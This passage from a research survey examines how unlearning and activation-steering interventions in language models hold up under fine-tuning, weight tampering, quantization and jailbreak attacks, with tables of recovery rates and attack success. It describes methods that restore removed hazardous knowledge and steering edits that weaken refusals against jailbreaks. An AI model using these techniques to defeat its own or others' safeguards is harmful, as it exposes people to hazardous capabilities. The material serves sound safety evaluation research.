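GraphSU leads over a tenfold range of limits on capability loss. SELU ranks first under the strictest limit, but it forgets almost nothing, and leakage stays close to its level of about 91% before unlearning. GRU ranks first under the loosest limit by badly damaging what the model should retain. A comparison therefore needs to set a minimum effect on the target as well as a maximum capability loss.

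### Hypervolume

Hypervolume is the area between a frontier and a reference point that is worse than every method on both measures. *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (2026), a paper on training with several objectives, calculates it by adding up the areas of rectangles, one for each point on the frontier. It then divides the sum by the whole area between the reference point and an ideal point, and a larger share is better.

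The reference point can decide the ranking. That paper sets it just beyond the worst value that any method in the comparison reached, with a margin of 0.05. Applying this rule to the perplexities of GraphSU and GRU, and taking 100% as the worst possible leakage, gives each method one rectangle:

area = (100 − leakage) × (reference perplexity − perplexity)

GRU has the worst perplexity in the comparison, so the reference is 79.16. GraphSU's area is 4,035 and GRU's is 3. If a collapsed model with a perplexity of 1,000 were added, the reference would move to 1,000.05, and the areas would become 52,999 for GraphSU and 56,979 for GRU. GRU would then rank above GraphSU, though neither method had changed. Using the logarithm of perplexity would prevent the reversal in this case, because huge values would no longer stretch the scale.

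*APEX* (2026), which trains image-generation models on several goals at once, uses the original model as the reference for its main results. This works when training should improve every measure. It would fail for most safety interventions because the original model has no collateral damage, so an intervention that caused any would be worse than the reference on that measure and would have zero area.

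A more useful summary gives the largest target effect within each of several limits on capability loss. In the steering example, Prompt Steering is best if relevance may fall by at most 0.2 points, LoRA if the limit is 0.35, LoReFT if it is 0.45 and A-PSR if it is 0.5. Developers can then find the best technique for the loss they can accept. Researchers who also report a single score should fix its weights, threshold or reference point before they see the results, and publish the operating points so that readers can recalculate it.

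## Whether the frontier predicts resistance to fine-tuning

Anyone who downloads an open model can fine-tune it, and some companies let customers fine-tune the models they host, so a model's weights may change after an intervention. Most of the evidence on whether the frontier predicts resistance to fine-tuning concerns unlearning. There, a good place on the frontier has been a poor guide to whether a model resists relearning (the return of removed knowledge after a short further fine-tuning), so developers still need a separate test. Models treated with some methods that had excellent trade-offs recovered almost all the removed knowledge.

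### High scores, high recovery

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, used eight methods to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from Llama 3 8B Instruct. They saved eight versions of the model during each method's training and scored every version:

score = [(A₀ − A) − (U₀ − U)] / (A₀ − 0.25)

A₀ and A are the accuracy on hazardous questions before and after unlearning, and 0.25 is the accuracy expected from guessing. U₀ and U measure general ability before and after unlearning, with half the weight on MT-Bench and a quarter each on MMLU and AGIEval, a set of exam questions. A score of 1 means the model does no better than guessing on hazardous questions and has lost no general ability. Representation rerouting lowered A from 0.70 to 0.26 and U from 0.65 to 0.64, so its score is (0.44 − 0.01) / 0.45 = 0.96.

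The researchers then tried to recover the knowledge with eleven attacks. Five searched for prompts that would elicit it, and six tampered with the model by disturbing its activations, pruning it or fine-tuning it. The table gives the percentage of hazardous questions answered correctly by each method's highest-scoring version. Among the less familiar methods, ELM trains the model to write like someone who lacks the knowledge, PB&J removes chosen directions from the activations, and TAR simulates fine-tuning attacks during training.

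| Method | Score | After unlearning | After strongest prompt attack | After strongest tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 70 | 75 | 71 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.96 | 26 | 28 | 66 |
| ELM | 0.95 | 24 | 38 | 71 |
| PB&J | 0.85 | 31 | 32 | 64 |
| RMU | 0.84 | 26 | 34 | 57 |
| Representation noising | 0.78 | 29 | 30 | 65 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 0.73 | 32 | 39 | 64 |
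| Gradient difference | 0.17 | 25 | 27 | 67 |
| TAR | 0.09 | 28 | 29 | 36 |

Rerouting has the best score and resisted prompt attacks almost perfectly, but tampering restored most of the accuracy that unlearning had removed. Tampering returned ELM, which has the second-best score, to the level of a model without unlearning. Only TAR resisted tampering, but its MT-Bench score fell from 7.8 to 1.2 out of 10, so few people would want to use the model.

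Che and colleagues do not report how the score relates to recovery, but their figures are enough to calculate it. Across the eight methods, the rank correlation between the score and accuracy after the strongest tampering is +0.44, so higher scores tended to go with more recovery. Leaving out gradient difference and TAR, the two methods that lost fluency, raises the correlation to +0.58. Neither correlation is statistically significant; with eight methods, the threshold is about 0.74. The data give no sign that a good trade-off makes a model robust, though they also do not establish that it makes one fragile.

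Two methods intended to be robust, representation noising and RMU with latent adversarial training, did no better than the rest. They ended at 65% and 64%, while RMU without latent adversarial training ended at 57%. The results all come from one base model, and the table compares only one operating point per method. The researchers released the model versions they saved during training, which others could use to test whether stronger unlearning with the same method resists tampering better.

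### What tampering says about prompt attacks

Developers who never release their weights may still want to run tampering tests, because fine-tuning attacks give a cautious estimate of the worst that prompts could do, including prompts nobody has tried yet. On 64 of 65 unlearned models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning attack recovered at least as much unlearned knowledge as the best prompt attack. It also did at least as well on 60 of the models when compared with a private prompt attack that the UK AI Security Institute ran and most of the researchers had not seen.

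Predicting which models will resist prompt attacks is harder. The success of pruning and of fine-tuning on harmless text correlated with the success of prompt attacks, though more weakly for the private attack. Success on one set of biology questions was a poor predictor of success on a different set.

Che and colleagues repeated the work with nine versions of Llama 3 8B, eight with refusal training and one trained to comply with everything. Tampering defeated all eight refusal-trained models, and fine-tuning was more effective than the best of the five prompt attacks on each. Across only nine models, the success of tampering did not clearly correlate with the success of those prompt attacks, but it did correlate with the success of Cascade, a private multi-turn attack. This part of the study did not measure general ability, so it cannot show whether a better refusal frontier predicts robustness.

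### Similar operating points, different recovery

*Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) makes a sharper comparison using the fictional writers in *TOFU*. It measures leakage by extraction strength, the share of an answer that the model can complete unaided. A model that needs the first 6 tokens of a 20-token answer to write the rest exactly has an extraction strength of 0.7.

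Before relearning, RMU's trade-off on Llama-3.2-3B looked close to ideal. Its leakage was 0.054 and its utility was 0.664, compared with 0.064 and 0.658 for a model that had never seen the forgotten authors. After relearning on data that included the forgotten facts, RMU's leakage rose to 0.755.

The score of the model never trained on the authors rose only to 0.082 under the same relearning. This control is essential because fine-tuning on forgotten facts could simply teach them again. The fine-tuning taught this model very little, so most of RMU's leakage must have come from knowledge still in the weights.

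NPO started with almost the same leakage (0.082) and utility (0.663) as RMU, but its leakage rose to only 0.281 after fine-tuning. An ordinary frontier would place the two methods close together and would not show this difference.

### Where the edit falls

Chen and colleagues argue that an unlearned model's resistance to relearning depends more on which weights have moved than on how far they have moved from the original. An earlier idea was that resistance increases with distance. Their argument is that the gradient for a weight is proportional to the input it receives, so fine-tuning hardly changes a weight whose input is close to zero on the new data. If unlearning edits weights that receive strong input on the forget set but almost none on the retain set, later training on retained data should leave the edit in place.

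For a weight W with typical input x_f on the forget set and x_r on the retain set, they define two kinds of importance:

F = |W| · x_f / x_r

R = |W| · x_r / x_f

If D is the list of squared changes to the weights, the forget-retain alignment gap is

gap = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D)

Suppose a model has two weights of size 1. The first has an input of 4 on the forget set and 1 on the retain set, and the second has the reverse. F is then (4, 0.25) and R is (0.25, 4). An edit to the first weight alone has a gap of 0.94. An equal edit to both weights has a gap of 0 whatever its size, although a larger edit would score as more robust on a measure of distance. Calculating the gap requires only some sample text and the two sets of weights, without any relearning.

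Across 30 models that had not collapsed, Chen and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.78 between the gap and the rise in leakage after relearning, compared with −0.36 for distance. A useful predictor should have a negative correlation. When they left out the models made with their own unlearning method, the correlations were −0.74 for the gap and −0.10 for distance.

The values they publish for each model do not fully support this. These values reproduce the −0.10 for distance but give only about −0.3 for the gap, a difference too large to come from rounding. With all 30 models, they give about −0.6. The gap is less informative among ordinary training methods, where it is always close to zero. RMU has a slightly higher gap than NPO on both model sizes, yet it recovered about three times as much. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the gap ranks such methods only coarsely. It seems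 useful for distinguishing selective edits from diffuse ones, but a developer choosing between NPO and RMU should still run the relearning test.

### The price of pruning

Chen and colleagues also turned the idea into an unlearning method, Forget-Retain Pruning (FRP). It ranks the weights in each row of a matrix by

S = rank(F) − β · rank(R) + λ · rank(|W|)

and sets those with the highest S to zero. A larger β gives more protection to weights that matter for the retain set, and λ favours large weights, whose removal has more effect. An earlier method, Selective Pruning, compares activity on the two sets in a similar way but removes whole neurons. These are the results on Llama-3.2-3B, averaged over three sizes of forget set:

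| Method | Leakage | Utility | Leakage after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the authors | 0.064 | 0.658 | 0.082 |
| NPO | 0.082 | 0.663 | 0.281 |
| RMU | 0.054 | 0.664 | 0.755 |
| Selective Pruning | 0.187 | 0.589 | 0.443 |
| FRP, β = 0 | 0.068 | 0.499 | 0.147 |
| FRP, β = 0.05 | 0.093 | 0.555 | 0.195 |

Before relearning, RMU dominates both versions of FRP. Afterwards, FRP leaks far less, but using it lowers utility by 11 to 17 points. FRP also reduced utility on a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, where MMLU accuracy fell by 12 points. The model's accuracy on cyberattack questions fell from 58.3% to 42.9%, and relearning on retained data did not raise it again.

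To check whether FRP was more robust only because it did more damage, the researchers raised the strength of RMU on a 1-billion-parameter model until utility fell to FRP's level. At a utility of about 0.52, relearning raised leakage by 0.28 to 0.49 with RMU and by 0.09 to 0.16 with FRP, so the location of the edit does seem to matter. But this comparison doesn't test robustness at the utility where most developers would want to operate. With the largest forget set, RMU normally kept a utility of 0.58 on this model, while the lightest pruning they tried left 0.54.

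Within FRP, stronger pruning increased robustness. As the share of weights removed rose from 0.5% to 10%, leakage after relearning on retained data fell from 0.219 to 0.064, but utility before relearning also fell, from 0.544 to 0.143. Pruning slows relearning but does not prevent it. At the default strength, after the longest relearning in the study, leakage reached 0.752 with FRP, 0.820 with NPO and 0.999 with RMU. Leakage also reached 0.365 in the model that had never been trained on data about the authors, so some of the leakage by then was new learning.

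### Why a broken model can look robust

A badly damaged model can appear robust because brief fine-tuning does not repair it. Gradient ascent reduced Zephyr-7B to chance accuracy on both cyberattack questions and MMLU. After relearning, its accuracy on the cyberattack questions rose only from 24.3% to 25.4%. Judged by recovery alone, this would be one of the most robust results in Chen and colleagues' study. TAR's resistance to tampering in Che and colleagues' experiments may have the same explanation.

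Fine-tuning sometimes restores the unlearned knowledge along with the lost capability. On the 1-billion-parameter model, gradient ascent cut utility to zero and leakage to 0.033. Relearning then restored utility to 0.60 and raised leakage to 0.486, so the facts were still in the model when it could no longer express them.

An intervention that removes almost no knowledge can also look robust to fine-tuning. When Chen and colleagues added random noise to the weights of Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy on cyberattack questions fell only from 58.3% to 56.2%. Fine-tuning then lowered it by another 2.7 points. Judged only by the change after fine-tuning, noise did better than FRP, where accuracy fell by 1.2 points, but the noise had removed so little knowledge that there was almost nothing to relearn.

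A robustness result needs to include measurements of target knowledge and general ability before and after relearning, not just the change in target knowledge. Where possible, it should also include results for a model that never had the knowledge.

### Robust to which kind of fine-tuning

NPO resisted relearning better than RMU in Chen and colleagues' experiments, but other kinds of training can reverse the order. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, compared twelve methods after relearning on the forgotten subject and after fine-tuning on unrelated tasks. Their results for hazardous biology on Qwen2.5-14B show the contrast, with accuracy in percent:

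| Test | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous questions after unlearning | 36 | 32 |
| The same after relearning on the subject | 69 | 79 |
| The same after training on mathematics | 60 | 32 |
| The same after training on textual inference | 70 | 35 |
| The same after training on sentiment | 53 | 36 |
| MMLU after unlearning | 72 | 76 |
| GSM8K after unlearning | 0 | 90 |

NPO resisted fine-tuning somewhat better than RMU when the new data concerned the forgotten subject, but RMU did much better on unrelated data and barely changed after training on mathematics. A company whose customers fine-tune models for everyday tasks might therefore prefer RMU. Neither method would protect an open model from someone who wants to recover the knowledge.

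The GSM8K scores suggest why NPO is weak. Fan and colleagues found that NPO had lowered the logits of all four answer options together, and that the model's written answers were often gibberish. Training on almost any task may restore the hazardous knowledge along with normal output, though they did not test this explanation directly. A developer would not have noticed the problem from MMLU scores, where the two methods differ by only 4 points.

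Even compressing a model can undo unlearning. After NPO had removed a model's knowledge of certain books, storing the weights at lower precision raised its score on questions about them from 2.1 to 30.3. Lower precision had no effect on hazardous knowledge removed with NPO. A claim of robustness should therefore name both the change to the weights and the kind of knowledge removed.

### Whether robustness has to cost ability

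Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, argue that forgetting, robustness and general ability form a three-way trade-off. They tested six unlearning methods on three models and tried to recover the forgotten facts by sampling many answers, changing the prompt or lowering the precision of the weights, but not by fine-tuning. The recovery rate is the share of apparently forgotten questions that the model answers correctly after an attack, and robustness is 1 minus the highest recovery rate.

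On Llama-3.1-8B, the PALU method had a forgetting score of 93.0% and a robustness of 87.1%, but kept only 49.9% of the model's reasoning ability. Some of that robustness may come from general damage to the model, given how much reasoning ability was lost. PALU's robustness also depended on the model, and on Qwen3-14B the most effective attack recovered 62% of what PALU had removed. RMU kept 99.2% of reasoning ability on Llama-3.1-8B, but it caused little forgetting and was easy to reverse. None of the six methods did well on all three measures, which shows that the combination is difficult but not that it is impossible.

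Sharpness-aware training is one attempt to achieve it. Ordinary unlearning lowers the forget loss L at the current weights W. The sharpness-aware version lowers the worst value nearby:

minimise over W: max L(W + δ), for every change δ no longer than ρ

If forgetting holds throughout that neighbourhood, a short fine-tuning should not be enough to escape it. A larger ρ makes the requirement stricter. Fan and colleagues found that adding this to NPO generally improved resistance to both relearning and unrelated training. So did adding invariant risk minimisation, which keeps the forgetting stable while the model also sees another task. That task was GSM8K, one of the three used to test robustness, so the method had an advantage there. TAR also improved robustness, but clearly reduced the model's ability to write useful answers. Latent adversarial training did not consistently improve on RMU,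 as in Che and colleagues' study.

JensUn offers stronger evidence that robustness need not be expensive. Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, train the model to answer forget questions with "No idea" and retain questions as the original model would. Both losses use the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two sets of token probabilities P and Q:

JSD = ½KL(P‖M) + ½KL(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q)

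This loss has an upper limit, unlike the forget loss in gradient difference. Its gradient is also small at first. If the model gives the first token of the refusal a probability of 0.001, the gradient on the logits has a size of about 0.007, compared with 2.0 for ordinary KL divergence. The retain loss therefore has time to take effect before the model has changed much.

The next table shows the percentage of 100 historical facts that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct revealed under at least one of several wordings of the prompt. The original model revealed 76%. On ordinary requests, the win rate compares the unlearned model's answers with the original's, and 0.5 means they are equally good.

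| Method | Unlearning steps | Win rate | After unlearning | After unrelated fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 200 | 0.22 | 2 | 51 | 53 |
| Gradient difference | 400 | 0.15 | 1 | 48 | 53 |
| RMU | 200 | 0.37 | 12 | 14 | 24 |
| RMU | 400 | 0.36 | 11 | 14 | 23 |
| JensUn | 200 | 0.48 | 0 | 3 | 23 |
| JensUn | 400 | 0.53 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The two JensUn models are almost indistinguishable before relearning, but relearning recovered 23% of the facts from the one with less training and 3% from the one trained twice as long. Doubling the training therefore made JensUn much more robust with no visible loss of capability, but it did not make RMU or gradient difference more robust. A developer who stopped as soon as the target effect levelled off would have chosen the more fragile JensUn model. Singh and colleagues also ran relearning on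 two of the five topics and tested the other three, where the share of facts recovered reached only 15% even after extended training.

JensUn may have caused capability loss that these tests hardly covered. In tests by Peleg and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Singh's, JensUn damaged neighbouring knowledge and often made the model produce gibberish. On Singh and colleagues' retain questions, accuracy fell only from 60.1% to 56.0%. An independent test would need to measure relearning and neighbouring knowledge on the same model.

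### Unlearning in directions that relearning misses

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, reach a conclusion similar to Chen and colleagues', but for activations. They sorted the directions in Llama-3.1-8B's activations by how much the forget text varied along each. Unlearning mostly changed the few dominant directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of the change there. It reversed much less along the minor directions. Their simplified theory puts the share reversed at approximately

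1 − exp(−cσ²T)

where σ² is the variance along the direction, T is the amount of relearning and c is a constant. With cT = 0.3, relearning reverses 95% of the change along a direction with a variance of 10, but only 3% where the variance is 0.1.

Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) removes the dominant directions from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss. An earlier technique, collapse of irrelevant representations (CIR), removes dominant directions from the training updates. The researchers added both to an unlearning loss called MLP Breaking, which pushes the outputs of MLP blocks away from their original directions. They then trained the unlearned model on one part of the forget set and tested it on a separate part, so that this training would not teach it the test answers. The table gives accuracy in percent.

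| Method | MMLU | Cyberattack questions | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1 | 57.6 | – |
| MLP Breaking | 61.8 | 27.3 | 55.8 |
| With MCU | 60.4 | 26.0 | 52.0 |
| With CIR | 65.0 | 20.2 | 37.2 |
| With CIR and MCU | 64.7 | 25.9 | 31.6 |

CIR improved all three measures, so greater robustness did not require a larger loss on MMLU. MCU alone helped little, but adding it to CIR lowered accuracy after relearning by another 5.6 points. With RMU, the combination also left MMLU at 64.7%, but relearning raised accuracy to 43.3%. These trade-offs still need to be tested on free-text responses.

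### Steering edits after ordinary fine-tuning

Because anyone with the weights can leave out a steering vector, a developer may prefer to build the edit into the weights. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, did this in five models by changing each matrix that writes to the activations:

W′ = W − a · ddᵀW

Here d is the unit vector in the direction of the behaviour, and a is the strength of the edit. When a = 1, the matrix's output has no component along d. The models were edited to suppress refusal, then fine-tuned on ordinary data that was not meant to reverse the edit. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests each model refused.

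| Model | Original | Edited | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97 | 8 | 63 | 8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96 | 1 | 51 | 1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 98 | 4 | 45 | 3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99 | 12 | 86 | 14 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60 | 4 | 62 | 10 |

On average, the edit lost 69% of its effect after supervised training and 2% after reinforcement learning. About 0.1% of the supervised examples were refusals, which was apparently enough to restore a behaviour the models had already learned. The two kinds of training used different data and settings, so the difference does not show that reinforcement learning generally preserves such edits better.

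The Llama models had a complete edit, while Qwen and SOLAR had a partial one, tuned to disturb harmless prompts less. The partial edits lasted less well, though this may depend more on the model than on how gentle the edit was. An edit for shorter answers, which used the tuned version in every model, followed the same pattern. Supervised training preserved it fully in the Llama models, mostly reversed it in Qwen and completely reversed it in SOLAR.

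In all these cases, the edit to the weights survived. Fine-tuning restored at most 0.79% of what the edit had removed along d, even where refusal returned completely, so refusal must have returned through a different mechanism. Predictors based only on weights, such as the alignment gap, may miss this kind of change. Glass and colleagues recommend testing the behaviour again after any further training, since the edited direction would look unchanged.

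## Whether the frontier predicts behaviour under unfamiliar and adversarial prompts

Most users of a hosted model cannot change its weights, but they can write any prompt they like. Unfamiliar prompts can worsen the trade-off even without hostile intent. Yang and colleagues found that most steering methods did more damage in other languages than in English, and Raj's steering for sycophancy lost over half its median effect on a new subject. Hostile prompts are a harder test because people choose them to make the model fail. Che and colleagues tested such attacks on models that had undergone unlearning. For steering, the main evidence comes from Goyal and Daumé, who found that an intervention could pass the ordinary tests and still make jailbreaks much more successful.

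### Three kinds of specificity

Goyal and Daumé call an intervention specific if it changes only its target, and they test this in three ways:

- General specificity means that fluency and unrelated abilities, such as mathematics, stay the same.
- Control specificity means that the control property, such as refusing harmful requests, holds on ordinary prompts.
- Robust specificity means that the control property also holds when the prompts change, for example when a user adds a jailbreak to a harmful request.

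Researchers who test interventions on new prompts usually check only whether the target effect carries over. None of the 12 earlier methods and benchmarks in Goyal and Daumé's review tested robust specificity.

Their main experiment aimed to reduce over-refusal in four instruction-tuned models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2-2B. They used DiffMean, a linear probe, ReFT-r1 and two further methods. A supervised steering vector (SSV) is trained to make the desired responses more likely. Partial orthogonalization (PartialOR) starts with a direction f for mistaken refusals and a direction t of length 1 for correct ones. It takes out some of their overlap,

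v = f − λ(t · f)t

and then removes v from the activations.

PartialOR is designed to protect correct refusals. To protect them in the other methods, the researchers added harmful requests paired with refusals to the training examples. They also chose the steering strength that best separated compliance with harmless requests from compliance with harmful ones. Neither step used jailbreaks. For the final test, they placed each of 25 known jailbreaks before each of 100 harmful requests, making 2,500 prompts.

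The table shows the changes on Llama-8B. The target effect is the rise in the share of harmless but alarming requests that the model answered. The safety scores are 1 minus the harmfulness that Llama Guard 2 assigned to the responses, so higher is safer.

| Method | Target effect | MMLU | Safety, plain harmful requests | Safety, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered score | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.55 |
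| DiffMean | +0.08 | −0.07 | −0.04 | −0.28 |
| Linear probe | +0.10 | 0.00 | −0.10 | −0.30 |
| SSV | +0.04 | −0.08 | +0.01 | −0.19 |
| ReFT-r1 | +0.05 | +0.03 | −0.03 | −0.23 |
| PartialOR | +0.09 | −0.01 | −0.03 | −0.25 |

General ability mostly held in all four models. The clear exception was SSV on Qwen, which lowered MMLU accuracy from 0.62 to 0.33. Safety on plain harmful requests mostly held too, and the linear probe's loss of 0.10 on Llama-8B was the largest. But safety under jailbreaks fell in every model with every method:

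| Model | Unsteered safety under jailbreaks | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.55 | 0.19 to 0.30 | 35% to 55% |
| Qwen-7B | 0.60 | 0.05 to 0.18 | 8% to 30% |
| Llama-3B | 0.92 | 0.08 to 0.15 | 9% to 16% |
| Gemma-2B | 0.60 | 0.10 to 0.16 | 17% to 27% |

Goyal and Daumé report relative drops in their text and absolute drops in their tables, which readers can easily confuse. Relative drops in safety can also make a strong model look less affected than it is. Llama-3B has the smallest relative drops at the top of the range, but its harmfulness score at least doubled, from 0.08 to between 0.16 and 0.23. Llama-8B's score rose from 0.45 to at most 0.75.

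Leaving the refusals out of the training examples made little difference. On Llama-8B, safety under jailbreaks fell by 0.27 to 0.32 for the four methods trained without them. Training a vector to preserve ordinary refusals therefore gave little protection against disguised requests.

### Which measure predicts the loss

On Llama-8B, an ordinary frontier of target effect against MMLU loss would have led a developer to the worst method for jailbreak resistance. The frontier consists of the linear probe and ReFT-r1. The linear probe had the largest target effect and no measured MMLU loss, but it lost the most safety under jailbreaks. SSV lost the least safety, although all four other methods dominate it on target effect and MMLU loss.

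SSV may have preserved more safety because it did little to reduce refusals. On a second set of harmless requests, it made Llama-8B refuse more often, while the linear probe raised the share answered by 0.32 and PartialOR raised it by 0.57.

One can test the pattern in every model by ranking the methods on target effect, MMLU loss and loss of safety under jailbreaks, then calculating the correlations between the rankings. Goyal and Daumé do not report these correlations, which are newly calculated from their published results. A correlation of 1 means that two rankings are identical. Tied methods share the average of their ranks.

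| Correlation with the loss under jailbreaks | Methods | Llama-8B | Qwen-7B | Llama-3B | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target effect | 5 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.29 | 0.82 |
| MMLU loss | 5 | −0.30 | −0.67 | −0.41 | −0.36 |
| Target effect, without refusals in training | 4 | 1.00 | 0.32 | −0.40 | 0.00 |

MMLU loss was not a useful warning sign in any model. Target effect looks like a good predictor in three of the four, but the evidence is weak because, with five methods, a correlation of at least 0.9 arises by chance about 4% of the time. The pattern also mostly disappears in the last row, perhaps because the target effects of those methods differed by only 0.02 on Qwen and 0.03 on Llama-3B.

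Target effect also does not predict which model will lose the most. Llama-3B had the largest target effects, up to 0.32, but fairly small absolute losses. Because each method was tested at only one setting per model, a method with a large effect may simply have been applied more strongly. Varying one method's coefficient and running the jailbreak test at each strength would show how much of the loss comes from strength.

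### Why disguised requests get through

Goyal and Daumé's explanation is that a jailbreak makes the model's internal representation of a harmful request resemble that of a harmless one. They plotted activations at layer 20 of Qwen along the two directions of greatest variation. Harmful requests with jailbreaks were markedly closer to harmless requests than harmful requests without jailbreaks were. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests will then also affect harmful requests with jailbreaks.

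An invented example shows how this can happen without affecting ordinary refusals. Suppose a model refuses any request whose harmfulness score is above 0. A plain harmful request scores 5, and the same request inside a jailbreak scores 1. A question about making a prop knife for a play also scores 1, so the model wrongly refuses to answer it. Steering subtracts 2 from every score. The model now answers the prop question, as intended, and still refuses the plain harmful request. But it also answers the jailbreak, because the jailbreak has the same score as the prop question.

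If this account is right, a better trade-off would require a direction that separates the two kinds of request. Such a direction may exist, since the plot shows only two of the thousands of dimensions.

Goyal and Daumé found a similar failure in their other case, which involves no refusals or attackers. They steered models to follow a supplied passage over the models' own memory, such as a passage naming the wrong winner of the 1994 college basketball championship. The robustness test instead supplied a distracting passage, such as one about the 1996 winner.

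On Qwen-7B, steering raised the share of answers that followed the altered passage from 0.55 to between 0.76 and 0.82. Accuracy without a passage changed by at most 0.05, but accuracy with a distracting passage fell from 0.25 to between 0.01 and 0.08. The other three models also became much worse at ignoring distractions. An irrelevant page from a search tool could trigger this failure, so developers who steer for faithfulness should include distracting passages in their tests.

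The same rank calculation gives a weaker version of the earlier pattern. The correlation between target effect and the loss under distraction was 0.53 on Llama-8B, 0.76 on Qwen, 0.11 on Llama-3B and 0.97 on Gemma. Target effect's correlation with MMLU loss ranged from −0.67 to 0.45.

### Overlap with the refusal direction

Steering can also weaken jailbreak resistance when its goal seems unrelated to refusal. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) used contrastive activation addition to steer six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters towards nine behaviours. They measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer, with plain requests and with two simple attack templates. Depending on the behaviour, steering raised this rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50.

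The behaviour a steering vector targeted was a poor guide to whether it made attacks more or less successful. Steering towards sycophancy generally made them more successful, as one might expect, but steering towards coordination with other AI systems made them less successful. Reversing a vector roughly reversed its effect on attack success.

A better guide was the vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction r, the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. For each vector v, Li and colleagues calculated how much the attack success rate rose per unit of steering coefficient and fitted a straight line:

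rise per unit = γ₀ + γ₁ cos(v, r)

With one attack template, the correlation was between −0.92 and −0.95 in five of the six models, so vectors that pointed away from refusal made attacks more successful. The smallest model, Qwen 3B, showed no relationship with this template (0.15) but showed one with the other template (−0.94) and with plain requests (−0.82).

The lines were steeper for larger Qwen models. The researchers interpret this as greater sensitivity, but differences in relative dose could produce the same trend.

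To test whether the overlap causes the harm, Li and colleagues removed it from each vector before steering:

v′ = v − (v · r)r

where r has length 1. This reduced the average size of the change in attack success by 11% to 25%, depending on the model. On Qwen 14B with one template, for example, the average change fell from 20.6 to 17.4 points. The overlap is therefore a cause, but most of the effect remained without it. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on several directions, and that later layers may rebuild the part they removed. Even so, calculating the similarity takes almost no compute once the refusal direction is known, so developers can use it to decide which vectors need the most testing.

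Even steering a model towards a file format can weaken refusal. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-2-7B to write in JSON. Valid output rose from 61% to 74%, but the share of plain harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0% to 11.5%. Steering also raised the success rate of an automatic attack that repeatedly rewrote its requests, from 77% to 89%. It changed next-token probabilities most at the start of the response, where a model usually begins either to refuse or to comply.

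Capability tests can miss a large increase in vulnerability to jailbreaks. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) steered Qwen2.5-14B to express more confidence in its abilities as a text model. MMLU accuracy fell by 0.8 points and GSM8K accuracy by 1.7. Attack success rose by 2.3 points on plain harmful requests and by 45.4 points with AutoDAN, an automatic method for generating jailbreaks.

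### Adding hostile prompts to the protected suite

A protected suite with a few jailbreaks would have exposed most of these failures. Developers could then reject the operating point or use the jailbreaks to build a better vector. Goyal and Daumé doubt that a vector built this way would work against new attacks. Results from other defences also show that a fixed set of attacks can mislead. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), one safeguard let through 3% of attempts by one automatic attack and 19% by another, although the second had far fewer tries.

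Evidence on building safer vectors is mixed. Xiong and colleagues made a vector from 50 harmless requests with compliant answers and 50 harmful ones with refusals. They compared it on Llama-3-8B with a vector trained only for compliance:

| Measure | Unsteered | Compliance vector | Mixed vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused (%) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Plain harmful requests that succeeded (%) | 4 | 36 | 5 |
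| Success of an automatic attack (%) | 73 | 93 | 76 |

The mixed vector avoided nearly all the harm, whereas similar training examples hardly helped in Goyal and Daumé's study. This may be partly because Xiong and colleagues' compliance vector had badly weakened ordinary refusals, which such examples can restore, while Goyal and Daumé's vectors had left them mostly intact. The mixed vector also had almost no benefit to preserve, since the model refused only 2% of harmless requests to begin with.

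Li and Kasneci offer better evidence that a correction can work against attacks it was not trained on. They search for a single direction to remove from a steering vector, then restore the vector's original length. Removing the direction is meant to keep the model's usual refusal words likely on harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones, and the search limits how far the steered behaviour may change. The harmful requests in training were either plain or inside one of three known templates.

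The researchers then tested three automatic attacks that the search had not used: GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR. The table gives the change in attack success relative to the unsteered model, in percentage points, averaged over three behaviours at a coefficient of 1.

| Model | GCG, original | GCG, corrected | AutoDAN, original | AutoDAN, corrected | PAIR, original | PAIR, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
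| Qwen2.5-7B | +5.6 | −10.5 | +16.2 | −19.2 | +5.5 | +1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +16.9 | +0.7 | +36.7 | +2.5 | +8.0 | +2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +12.4 | +1.9 | +14.3 | +0.1 | +8.2 | +1.5 |

The correction removed most of the added risk from all three attacks, so training on known attacks reduced the weakness rather than just shifting it to another attack. It kept the steering effect almost unchanged on average in Qwen-7B and Llama, and kept about 88% of it in Qwen-14B. On harmless requests with alarming wording, refusals were at most 3.2 points above the unsteered level.

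Some individual results were weaker than the averages. At a coefficient of 1.5, the corrected corrigibility vector on Llama still raised the success of one training template by 12.5 points, down from 47.2 points with the original vector.

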